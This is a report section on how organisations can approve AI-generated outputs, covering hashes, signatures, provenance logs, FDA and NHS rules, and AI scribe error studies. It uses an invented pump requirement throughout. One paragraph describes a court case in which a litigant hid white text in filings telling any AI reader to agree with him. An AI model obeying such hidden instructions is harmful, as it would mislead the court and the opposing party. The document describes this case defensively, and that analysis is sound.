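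*If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, a commentary by Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, concludes from the case that organisations should tie approval to a specific version so that later changes are visible. The conclusion is sound, but Hopkins treats the lawyer's checking as a fact and does not mention the law that the revised petition left out. A version record could have prevented the wrong filing but not that omission. It could also have settled whether the revised petition existed before the lawyer filed the other one, which was disputed because the court had only his word for it.

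According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a federal court in New York ordered another lawyer to describe in detail how she had drafted two briefs that contained fabricated citations. She described her "typical" process but never gave the source of the citations, and the court fined her $2,500. The invented pump manufacturer would likewise be unable to tell investigators where "5 seconds" came from unless it had kept the prompt, the output and the edits.

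### How a record reveals tampering

"Tamper-evident" describes such a record more accurately than the common term "immutable", because someone may still be able to change the record, but only in a way that others can detect. Engineers build one from four techniques, which fix the content, the signer, the time and the sequence of events.

The record first needs to identify the exact content, which it can do with a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, and changing one character of the file gives an unrelated code. Version 1 of SR-112, which says "5 seconds", has hash A, and the corrected version 2 has hash B. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, or about 10⁷⁷, so the chance that any two of a billion files share a code by accident is less than one in 10⁵⁹. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash on purpose, although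 researchers have done it with older functions.

A hash covers every byte of a file, including content a reader may not see. Saving a document again can change its hash without changing a word, so the approver should sign the exact file that the company will release. Hidden content is a more serious problem. Hopkins describes *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant put white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. A hash would have covered the hidden text too, and a person could have signed the file without knowing the text was there. An approver therefore needs a plain-text view of whatever the model received.

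The approver also needs a digital signature, because the hash does not show who approved the file. The approver holds a private key that nobody else should be able to use, and anyone can have the matching public key. Software uses the private key and hash B to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches hash B. If someone attaches the same signature to version 1, the check fails because version 1 has hash A.

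A picture of a signature offers no such protection. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber.

A valid digital signature identifies only a key, so the company has to check who receives each key and prevent colleagues from sharing them. The signature also doesn't show that the signer read anything. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer admitted that he had not read the case law in a court paper with at least eight AI-invented citations. He "simply signed his name". A digital signature would have identified him more securely, but it would not have shown any more about what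 he had checked.

An outside party must confirm the time, because anyone who controls a computer can change its clock. A timestamp authority receives the hash, adds the time and signs the two together. It never sees the document, so the company can use an outside service without disclosing its designs. The timestamp proves that the file existed by the stated time, though the file may be much older. In JMOR, a timestamp from before the filing would have shown that the revised petition already existed, which would have supported the lawyer's account.

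Finally, an append-only log exposes deletion and backdating. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and H is the hash function, the log computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

If entry 40 records a failed bench test and someone later removes it, the hashes for entry 41 and every later entry no longer match. Inserting a backdated approval breaks the chain in the same way.

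A company that runs its own log can get around this by recalculating every hash after the change, or by deleting the most recent entries. Regularly sending the latest hash to someone the company does not control, such as an auditor or a timestamp authority, prevents both. If the company sends the hash once a day, it can still rewrite that day's entries without detection, but not older ones.

These techniques would help people work out afterwards what had happened, but they would not stop the wrong file from going out. To prevent the error, software has to calculate the file's hash at release and block the file unless an approver has signed that hash. In the invented case, this would stop version 1 from entering the controlled file under a signature for version 2. The lawyer in JMOR promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct draft, but that relies on the same person remembering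 to check.

### Standards for recording where an item came from

A tamper-evident log keeps whatever people put into it, so the company also needs a consistent way to describe how each output was produced. W3C PROV, a set of specifications that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for this with three basic types: entities (things such as documents), activities (things that happen over time) and agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility for an activity). For SR-112, the draft is an entity, the drafting run is the activity that generated it, and the hazard list is an entity that the run used. The model is a software agent that acted on behalf of a named engineer.

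That last relation should always be in the record, because PROV uses "responsibility" loosely enough to include software, and a model cannot be held accountable for an approval. PROV also has no signatures of its own, so anyone who can edit the file can change the recorded history.

in-toto, an open framework from software security, adds the signatures. Its basic unit is an attestation, a signed statement that names an item by its hash and says something about it, such as which tests someone ran. A project's owner can also sign a plan, called a layout, which lists the expected steps and who may carry out each one. The checking software then compares the signed records with the plan and can require the file leaving one step to have the same hash as the file entering the next. If the lawyer in JMOR had set up such a plan and his account is true, the check would have failed between revising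 and filing, because different files left the first step and entered the second.

The build levels in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) rank provenance records by how hard they are to forge. At the first level, a record exists, but a developer could have written anything in it. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the people whose software it builds. The pump's manufacturer could apply the same idea by having its drafting tool write the provenance record automatically, so that the engineer who wants the draft approved cannot edit the record.

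SLSA suits compilers better than language models. A company can hash its source code and compiler, but it usually cannot hash a model that runs on a supplier's computers. For such a model, the company can record only the supplier's version name, and it has to trust the supplier not to change the model behind that name.

These attestations still need a log that outsiders can trust. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) project, aims to provide one. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about an item and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that it is in the log. The design also addresses equivocation, in which a log's operator shows one history to the approver and another to the regulator.

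The IETF published the design in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It is a Proposed Standard, the first of two levels on the IETF's standards track. The companion specification, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), describes the messages that software exchanges with a transparency service. It is less advanced and was still on its tenth draft in May. A manufacturer that adopts SCITT now should expect some changes in the software, but it can already use hashes, signatures and timestamps, which are much older.

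### The approval package for SR-112

The approval package is the fixed set of records that an approver examines and signs. One signature can cover the whole package. The company lists every file with its hash, and the approver signs the hash of that list, so changing, adding or removing any file invalidates the signature.

The table shows what the package should contain and how it might look when SR-112 version 1 reaches the approver. All the entries are invented.

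| Item | What the approver can check | Entry for SR-112 version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | Whether this is the text that the company will release | "The pump must stop within 5 seconds of detecting a bubble above 100 microlitres"; hash A |
| Model, version, settings and prompt | What the engineer asked for and what produced the answer | Drafting model 3.1, default settings; the prompt asked for a requirement to control H-07 and gave no time limit |
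| Source documents by version | Whether the model had the right documents, in current versions | Hazard list version 4 and writing guide version 2; no clinical analysis |
| Linked hazard and claims | What would be affected if the text were wrong | H-07, G3 and G4; G4 depends on clinical analysis version 3, which allows 0.5 seconds |
| Raw test results | Whether the measurements support the claim, whatever the verdict | The prototype stopped after 4 seconds; verdict "pass" against a limit of 5 |
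| Judge score, judge version and known miss rate | How much reassurance the score gives | 0.94 from judge version 2; miss rate for wrong time limits never measured |
| Discarded drafts and failed runs | Whether someone chose a favourable result from several | First draft said 0.5 seconds but omitted the bubble size, so the engineer generated another; one bench run abandoned after a timer fault |
| Human edits | What people changed after generation, and why | None |
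| Open defeaters and assumptions | Which doubts remain | The detector may miss bubbles; the argument assumes that the hazard list is complete |
| Approver's name, role, time and meaning of signature | Whether the right person is deciding, and what exactly they are accepting | Empty until the decision |

The problem isn't visible in the first row, where the sentence is clear and has the right unit. The first warning is in the third row, which shows that neither document the model received contains a stop time, so "5 seconds" has no source. The approver can compare it with the half a second in the fourth row. The difference matters because, in the test results, the prototype passes only against the draft limit. The first draft had the right number, so the error came in when the engineer asked the model to add the bubble size.

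An approver with 20 minutes might miss this if the ten items arrived as ten attachments. The front page should place every safety-critical number beside the passage it should match, for example "5 seconds" beside "0.5 seconds, clinical analysis version 3". Conventional software can fill in that page for numbers that engineers have declared as separate fields. Declaring them this way would also let the argument graph's validator catch the error. The approver should still open the analysis to confirm that the 0.5 seconds refers to the same bubble size and flow rate.

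An approver cannot interpret favourable results without records of the discarded drafts and failed runs. Suppose a judge model wrongly passes one in ten faulty drafts. If an engineer generates ten faulty drafts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The engineer can then submit that draft with a good score. Bench tests have the same weakness. A pump that stops in time in only 80% of trials has about a 33% chance of passing five in a row, but if the technician may run the series up to three times and report only the best, the chance rises to about 70%.

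The approver refuses version 1, and the log records the refusal, the reason and hash A. An engineer then corrects the limit to half a second, which creates version 2 with hash B and requires a new package. The prototype now fails its test, so the manufacturer has to build a faster pump before the package can support G3. The refusal stays in the log, so if somebody later sends version 1 to a more lenient approver, that approver can see that a colleague has already rejected it.

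The last row needs more than the word "approved", which would be as ambiguous as the signatures on British military safety reports. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) gives a signature a more precise meaning. Anyone who signs a court filing now also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". For SR-112 version 2, the signature could mean "I have compared the stop time with clinical analysis version 3 and approve this requirement for the ward pump." If the signer never made the comparison, they have made a specific false statement and cannot easily say later that they approved only the format.

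A package like this takes time to check, and Hopkins warns that such work may fall on a few experienced staff. Software can collect most of the ten items automatically, but automating the reading would defeat the purpose of having an approver. For outputs with minor consequences, the first, third and last rows may be enough.

### Part 11 and the draft of Annex 11

US rules on electronic records already require some of this. 21 CFR Part 11, set out in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), covers electronic records that any FDA regulation requires, so it can apply to a pump's design records as well as to a drug plant's procedures.

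Annex 11 is the European guideline on computerised systems in drug manufacturing, so it does not cover the pump. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping an audit trail. A much longer draft revision, released for consultation alongside draft Annex 22, would make the audit trail a general expectation.

| Part 11 | What it requires | Part of the approval package | Draft Annex 11 |
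|---|---|---|---|
| 11.10(e) | Secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of entries that create, modify or delete records; changes must not obscure earlier information | Discarded drafts, failed runs and human edits, all held in the log | An automatic audit trail of who did what, when and, for changes, why; users cannot edit it or switch it off |
| 11.50 | The signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, in every readable copy | The approver's entry | Similar details, including the meaning, which the 2011 version does not mention |
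| 11.70 | A link between signature and record, so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature by ordinary means | The signature on the hash of the package list | A permanent link; if someone changes a signed record, it must show as unsigned |

Part 11 does not require most of the techniques described above. It distinguishes an electronic signature, which can be any symbol a person adopts as the equivalent of their handwritten signature, from a digital signature, which uses cryptography. In a closed system, where the people responsible for the records also control access to them, an ordinary electronic signature is enough if the software links it to the record. In an open system, companies must add measures such as encryption and digital signature standards when circumstances require them. A manufacturer that keeps its drafts on an AI supplier's service may well be using an open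 system.

In 2003 guidance, FDA also said it intended to use discretion in enforcing the audit trail rule, 11.10(e), although companies still have to meet the record-keeping requirements of other regulations.

The rule is from 1997, and its wording has gaps for generative AI. The log should record an AI agent's edits and the person who started the agent. Section 11.10(e) refers to "operator entries and actions", so if an agent rewrites SR-112 overnight, a company could argue that no operator did anything, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument. The three sections don't mention prompts, model versions, judge scores or defeaters, so a company can comply with all three and still give its approver a signed copy of "5 seconds" and nothing to compare it with.

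### What an unaltered record cannot prove

A tamper-evident record shows that nobody has changed an item since it entered the log. If a technician types 0.4 seconds for a pump that took 4 seconds, the log will preserve the wrong time with a valid signature and an accurate timestamp. Automatic capture from the test equipment reduces this risk, but somebody still has to check that the timer was working.

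Showing that the log is complete is harder. An engineer can draft SR-112 with a chatbot on a personal account and paste in the result, and the log will show a human edit with no earlier drafts. Some omissions become visible if the drafting tool and the test equipment log the start of each run, before anyone knows the result, because a run with no recorded result then needs an explanation. This works only for runs on the company's own systems, so the company may have to restrict which tools engineers use for safety-critical text.

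The list of open defeaters has a similar weakness. An empty list may mean that several people tried to defeat the argument and failed, or that nobody tried. The package should therefore record who looked for defeaters and how.

The company has to keep the output itself, byte for byte, because hash A is useless without a file to compare it with. Keeping only the prompt would save storage, but a rerun may not reproduce the output. Many models choose words partly at random. Even when an engineer turns that off, a hosted model may give different answers, because the supplier processes requests in changing groups, and small rounding differences can change which word the model chooses. Suppliers also retire old models. If a rerun of the SR-112 prompt gives "0.5 seconds", that does not show that the original run did. Reruns are still useful for finding out how often the model makes the error.

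The most awkward limit on an unalterable record is privacy law, which may require a company to delete part of it. Suppose an engineer gives the drafting model a hospital's report of an air bubble incident, and the report names the patient. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some circumstances have their personal data erased. Exceptions include data that a company must keep by law, but the patient's name is unlikely to be needed to explain a stop time.

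The usual solution is to keep the report outside the log and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the report without breaking any later entry. Anyone can still recover a short text, such as a name, from its hash by hashing a list of likely candidates and looking for a match. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the report before hashing it, stores the number with the report, and deletes both together. It should also log who ordered the deletion and why, so that an investigator does not mistake it for tampering.

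Regulators might still treat the remaining hash as personal data in some cases, and after the deletion nobody can check what the model read. It is safer to remove the patient's details before giving the report to the model, then hash and keep the edited copy.

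## Approving outputs produced in use and after model changes

SR-112 can be held until someone has checked its approval package. One version of the hypothetical pump writes advice for a nurse during use, and that advice cannot be held for a check. An approver can still take responsibility for this pump, but has to approve something other than the text of the advice.

### What the approver accepts instead of the text

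Whoever signs SR-112 approves a single output, meaning one exact text for one use. Approving a rule means accepting a condition under which software releases outputs that nobody has read, such as a minimum judge score for low-risk procedures. York's pre-operative system uses such a rule and calls in a person only when the models' summaries differ enough. Approving a system within stated limits means accepting a particular model, prompt and set of filters for a stated use, along with every output the system produces in that use.

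The approver of a rule or a system accepts an error rate, a monitoring plan, a stopping condition and a fallback. The table gives invented examples.

| What the approver accepts | Rule that releases low-risk procedures | System that writes the pump's bedside advice |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | At most 1 in 100 released procedures is wrong | At most 1 in 1,000 pieces of advice has a serious error |
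| Monitoring plan | Engineers read 100 released procedures a month | Nurses and engineers read 3,000 logged pieces of advice a month |
| Stopping condition | Four wrong procedures in a month | Eight serious errors in a month |
| Fallback | Engineers read every procedure | The pump displays fixed instructions |

The company has to choose the sample size and the error threshold together. If it read only 300 pieces of advice a month and stopped the system at the first serious error, it would stop needlessly in about 26% of months when the true rate was still 1 in 1,000. If the rate had risen to 5 in 1,000, it would still miss the rise in 22% of months. Reading 3,000 and stopping at eight errors cuts needless stops to about 1% of months and catches the fivefold rise 98% of the time. At two minutes each, reading 3,000 pieces takes 100 hours a month.

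Because a single piece of advice could kill someone, the pump also needs a lock that keeps it stopped while there is air in the line. Like the manager who sets a score threshold, the approver is responsible for these choices, not for any particular sentence.

### Clinical note tools in the NHS

Ambient scribes are AI tools that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. The hospital approves the system, and the clinician approves each note before it enters the patient's record. The clinician is unusually well placed to approve the note because they were in the room and can compare the draft with what happened.

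NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, divides the work between three parties:

- **The supplier** completes the safety documents that DCB0129 requires and registers the product with the UK's medical device regulator. It adds safeguards to keep the output within its intended use, and provides evidence of real benefit in NHS care.
- **The hospital** meets its own duties under the companion standard, DCB0160, and trains staff. It audits the notes, and it collects and analyses monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.
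- **The clinician** reviews, corrects and approves each output before anyone acts on it. In separate advice, NHS England tells professionals to check first that their organisation has approved the product.

NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but listing a supplier does not mean approving its system. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements. NHS England tells hospitals to define accuracy metrics but gives no number, so each hospital's approver has to decide what error rate is tolerable and when staff go back to typing.

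Ontario's approval of AI scribe suppliers shows how system approval can go wrong. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 11 of the 20 approved suppliers had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification, and five had not submitted the required threat and privacy assessments. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, says testers found at least one problem with every supplier. Tools from 45% of suppliers fabricated content and tools from 30% left something out, but these figures don't measure the share of notes with errors.

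Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that Will Falk, a consultant, objects that the evaluation is several years old and that newer systems are better. The C.D. Howe Institute says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Whichever date is right, the assessments would still be missing even with a better model.

### Errors before and after the clinician signs

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' ratings of 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, about 400 notes across the pilot would have contained such an error. One draft told a patient with ankle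 pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. The physicians rated drafts of their own visits, so they could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing.

Users of later tools describe similar problems. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used a scribe. About a third of the users said they found errors often or always, and 14% judged the errors significant to critical. Only 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. These are self-reports from people who chose to adopt the technology.

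Most studies assess the draft note, but whoever approves the system needs to know how many errors remain after the clinician signs it. UW Medicine (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. The AI notes were generally worse. The Hospitalist quotes a specialist who objected that the study did not test AI notes that a clinician had edited, even though clinicians normally edit a scribe's notes.

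The best figure for signed notes comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This strongly supports having someone approve each note.

But garbled words are easier to spot than omissions, and physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors. Physicians also have little time for editing. In simulations cited by the same review, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average. Most of the surveyed GPs see at least 26 patients a day, so editing one draft per patient at that pace would take them nearly two hours.

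Clinicians make substantial corrections to AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that edits most often concerned clinical facts, such as orders (40%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and much less often language style (7.2%). In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none, which suggests they were mostly adding missing information.

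The amount of editing is poor evidence of how carefully a clinician checked a note. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched, but 68% of the rated drafts had raised no concern, so an unedited note may not have needed changes. A clinician can also add 50 words and miss a wrong dose. A hospital has to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings to find out which errors remain in signed notes.

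Some edits make a note more accurate, but others introduce new problems. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) complained that the tool turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Similarly, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that edits add uncertainty more often than they remove it. However, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' edits also added stigmatising terms more often than they removed them.

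In some visits the clinician cannot recognise the error. In the simulated visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. The note would match what a clinician relying on the same interpreter had heard. Blease and colleagues' respondents also reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient's history was complex. A hospital can use such findings to limit its approval, for example by excluding interpreted visits or requiring a second check by someone who speaks the patient's language.

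### Events that void an approval

A signed note stays approved when the supplier changes the model, because the signature covers the note's text. But approval of the rule or system should lapse, because the approver accepted an error rate measured on the old version. Five kinds of change should cause this approval to lapse.

| Change | Example for a scribe | What the approver needs before approving again |
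|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier installs a new language model | Error and omission rates on a fixed set of recorded visits |
| Prompt | The hospital asks for shorter notes | The omission rate for the shorter notes |
| Source data | The scribe starts using old records as well as the conversation | Tests for outdated facts and facts about the wrong person |
| Threshold | Software releases letters that score 0.8 instead of 0.9 | The error rate among letters that score between 0.8 and 0.9 |
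| Intended use | The scribe starts suggesting diagnoses | A revised safety case and, in England, regulatory approval of the new function |

The way a product is used can change without a software update. NHS England warns that a clinician's instructions may lead an AI scribe to produce output beyond its intended purpose, such as feedback on the consultation. A supplier can also replace a hosted model without telling the hospital, so the contract should require notice. Until someone approves the new version, the hospital uses the fallback, which may be the old version or typed notes.

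### Approving changes in advance

Repeating the whole approval for every small improvement would discourage manufacturers from making any. FDA normally expects a new submission for a significant change to a device, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes an exception that Congress created in 2022, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA lists three parts of the plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with the plan without a new submission.

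A PCCP is therefore an approved rule for changes. The invented manufacturer might plan to retrain its bubble detector for new infusion sets, on condition that the new version misses none of 30,000 dangerous bubbles in a stored test. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the new version misses no more than about one in 10,000. The manufacturer could not release a version under the plan if it failed the test or if it also detected blocked lines, a change the plan does not describe. Someone at the company would still have to decide whether each change met the conditions.

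The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to implement changes exactly as set out in their predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

No authorised plan appears to cover a generative function. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, out of about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. In March, FDA gave a patient-facing generative application from RecoveryAI a "breakthrough" designation, but that is not permission to sell it. The Congressional Research Service's statement is about devices, so an authorised plan to add a generative function to a conventional device could still exist, though this is unlikely.

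A plan for a generative function would be harder to write. FDA has noted that developers typically cannot know everything in a generative model's training data, and a manufacturer that uses a supplier's model may not know what the supplier will change next. The manufacturer could still specify the tests that any replacement model must pass. Many US scribes may never need a plan, because the law excludes some administrative and patient-record software from the definition of a device. In England, a scribe that summarises a consultation probably counts as a device.

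### An automated policy instead of human approval

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, Zhao argues that a manually written safety case cannot keep up with a system that changes every week or every day. Zhao replaces human approval of each change with a policy that software applies to return "go" or "no go".

The policy works on small machine-readable records. Each record names a property, such as factual accuracy, and gives a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the value holds. A hash ties the record to the exact model or dataset. Other rules determine how these values change when engineers modify or combine components. The linked records make up a safety case that the software keeps up to date.

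Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and engineers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92.

After release, an automatic fact-checker samples the chatbot's answers. The policy requires an error rate below 3%, and software alerts the engineers if the rate breaks that limit. If the rate exceeds 4%, the software also restores the previous version. In the example, the rate rises from 2% to 5%, which triggers both responses.

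By Zhao's estimate, software can check the whole case in seconds, and after a small change it needs to recheck only the parts the change affects. By contrast, a committee that meets once a month could leave a known fault in use for weeks, and one that has to approve a change every day may start signing without reading, as the Nimrod signatories did.

But the policy depends on the quality of the evidence and of the rules for combining it. The figure of 0.92 is for the documents, not the answers. If half the questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is 0.875. Zhao also suggests giving a pair of models the robustness score of the weaker one, and calls this conservative. For models scoring 0.8 and 0.6, the pair would score 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, the true value could be as low as 0.4.

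The fact-checker is another weak point. If it catches only half of the errors and raises no false alarms, a true error rate of 5% appears as 2.5%, and the policy triggers no action. A checker for clinical notes could easily miss half of the omissions.

Even falling back to the previous version may not help. Zhao attributes the rise in errors to users asking about topics that the documents did not cover well, and the previous version would probably have the same gap. A fallback has to suit the cause of the failure, and here the chatbot should perhaps decline those questions or pass them to a person.

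Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept and does not claim that one example shows the framework works everywhere. Zhao also concedes that automation works best for measurable properties, and proposes an optional gate for other questions. At this gate, the policy returns "go" only if an expert has reviewed the change and signed.

Humans can therefore still give approval at this gate and when deciding whether to adopt the policy. The policy needs an approver because someone has to choose the 3% and 4% limits, the rules for combining values and the fallback. Zhao does not discuss who that should be.

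That approval must also cover the definitions behind the policy. In Zhao's design, engineers can change what counts as "truthful" without editing any policy that requires the system to be truthful. This makes maintenance easier, but it would also let someone weaken the test without changing the approved policy.

If the hypothetical manufacturer used such a policy for its bedside advice, the approver would sign one package containing the policy, its definitions, the fact-checker's measured miss rate and the approval's expiry date. A reworded prompt that passed the tests could then be used on the wards the same day, but a change to the lock that keeps the pump stopped would need a signature first.
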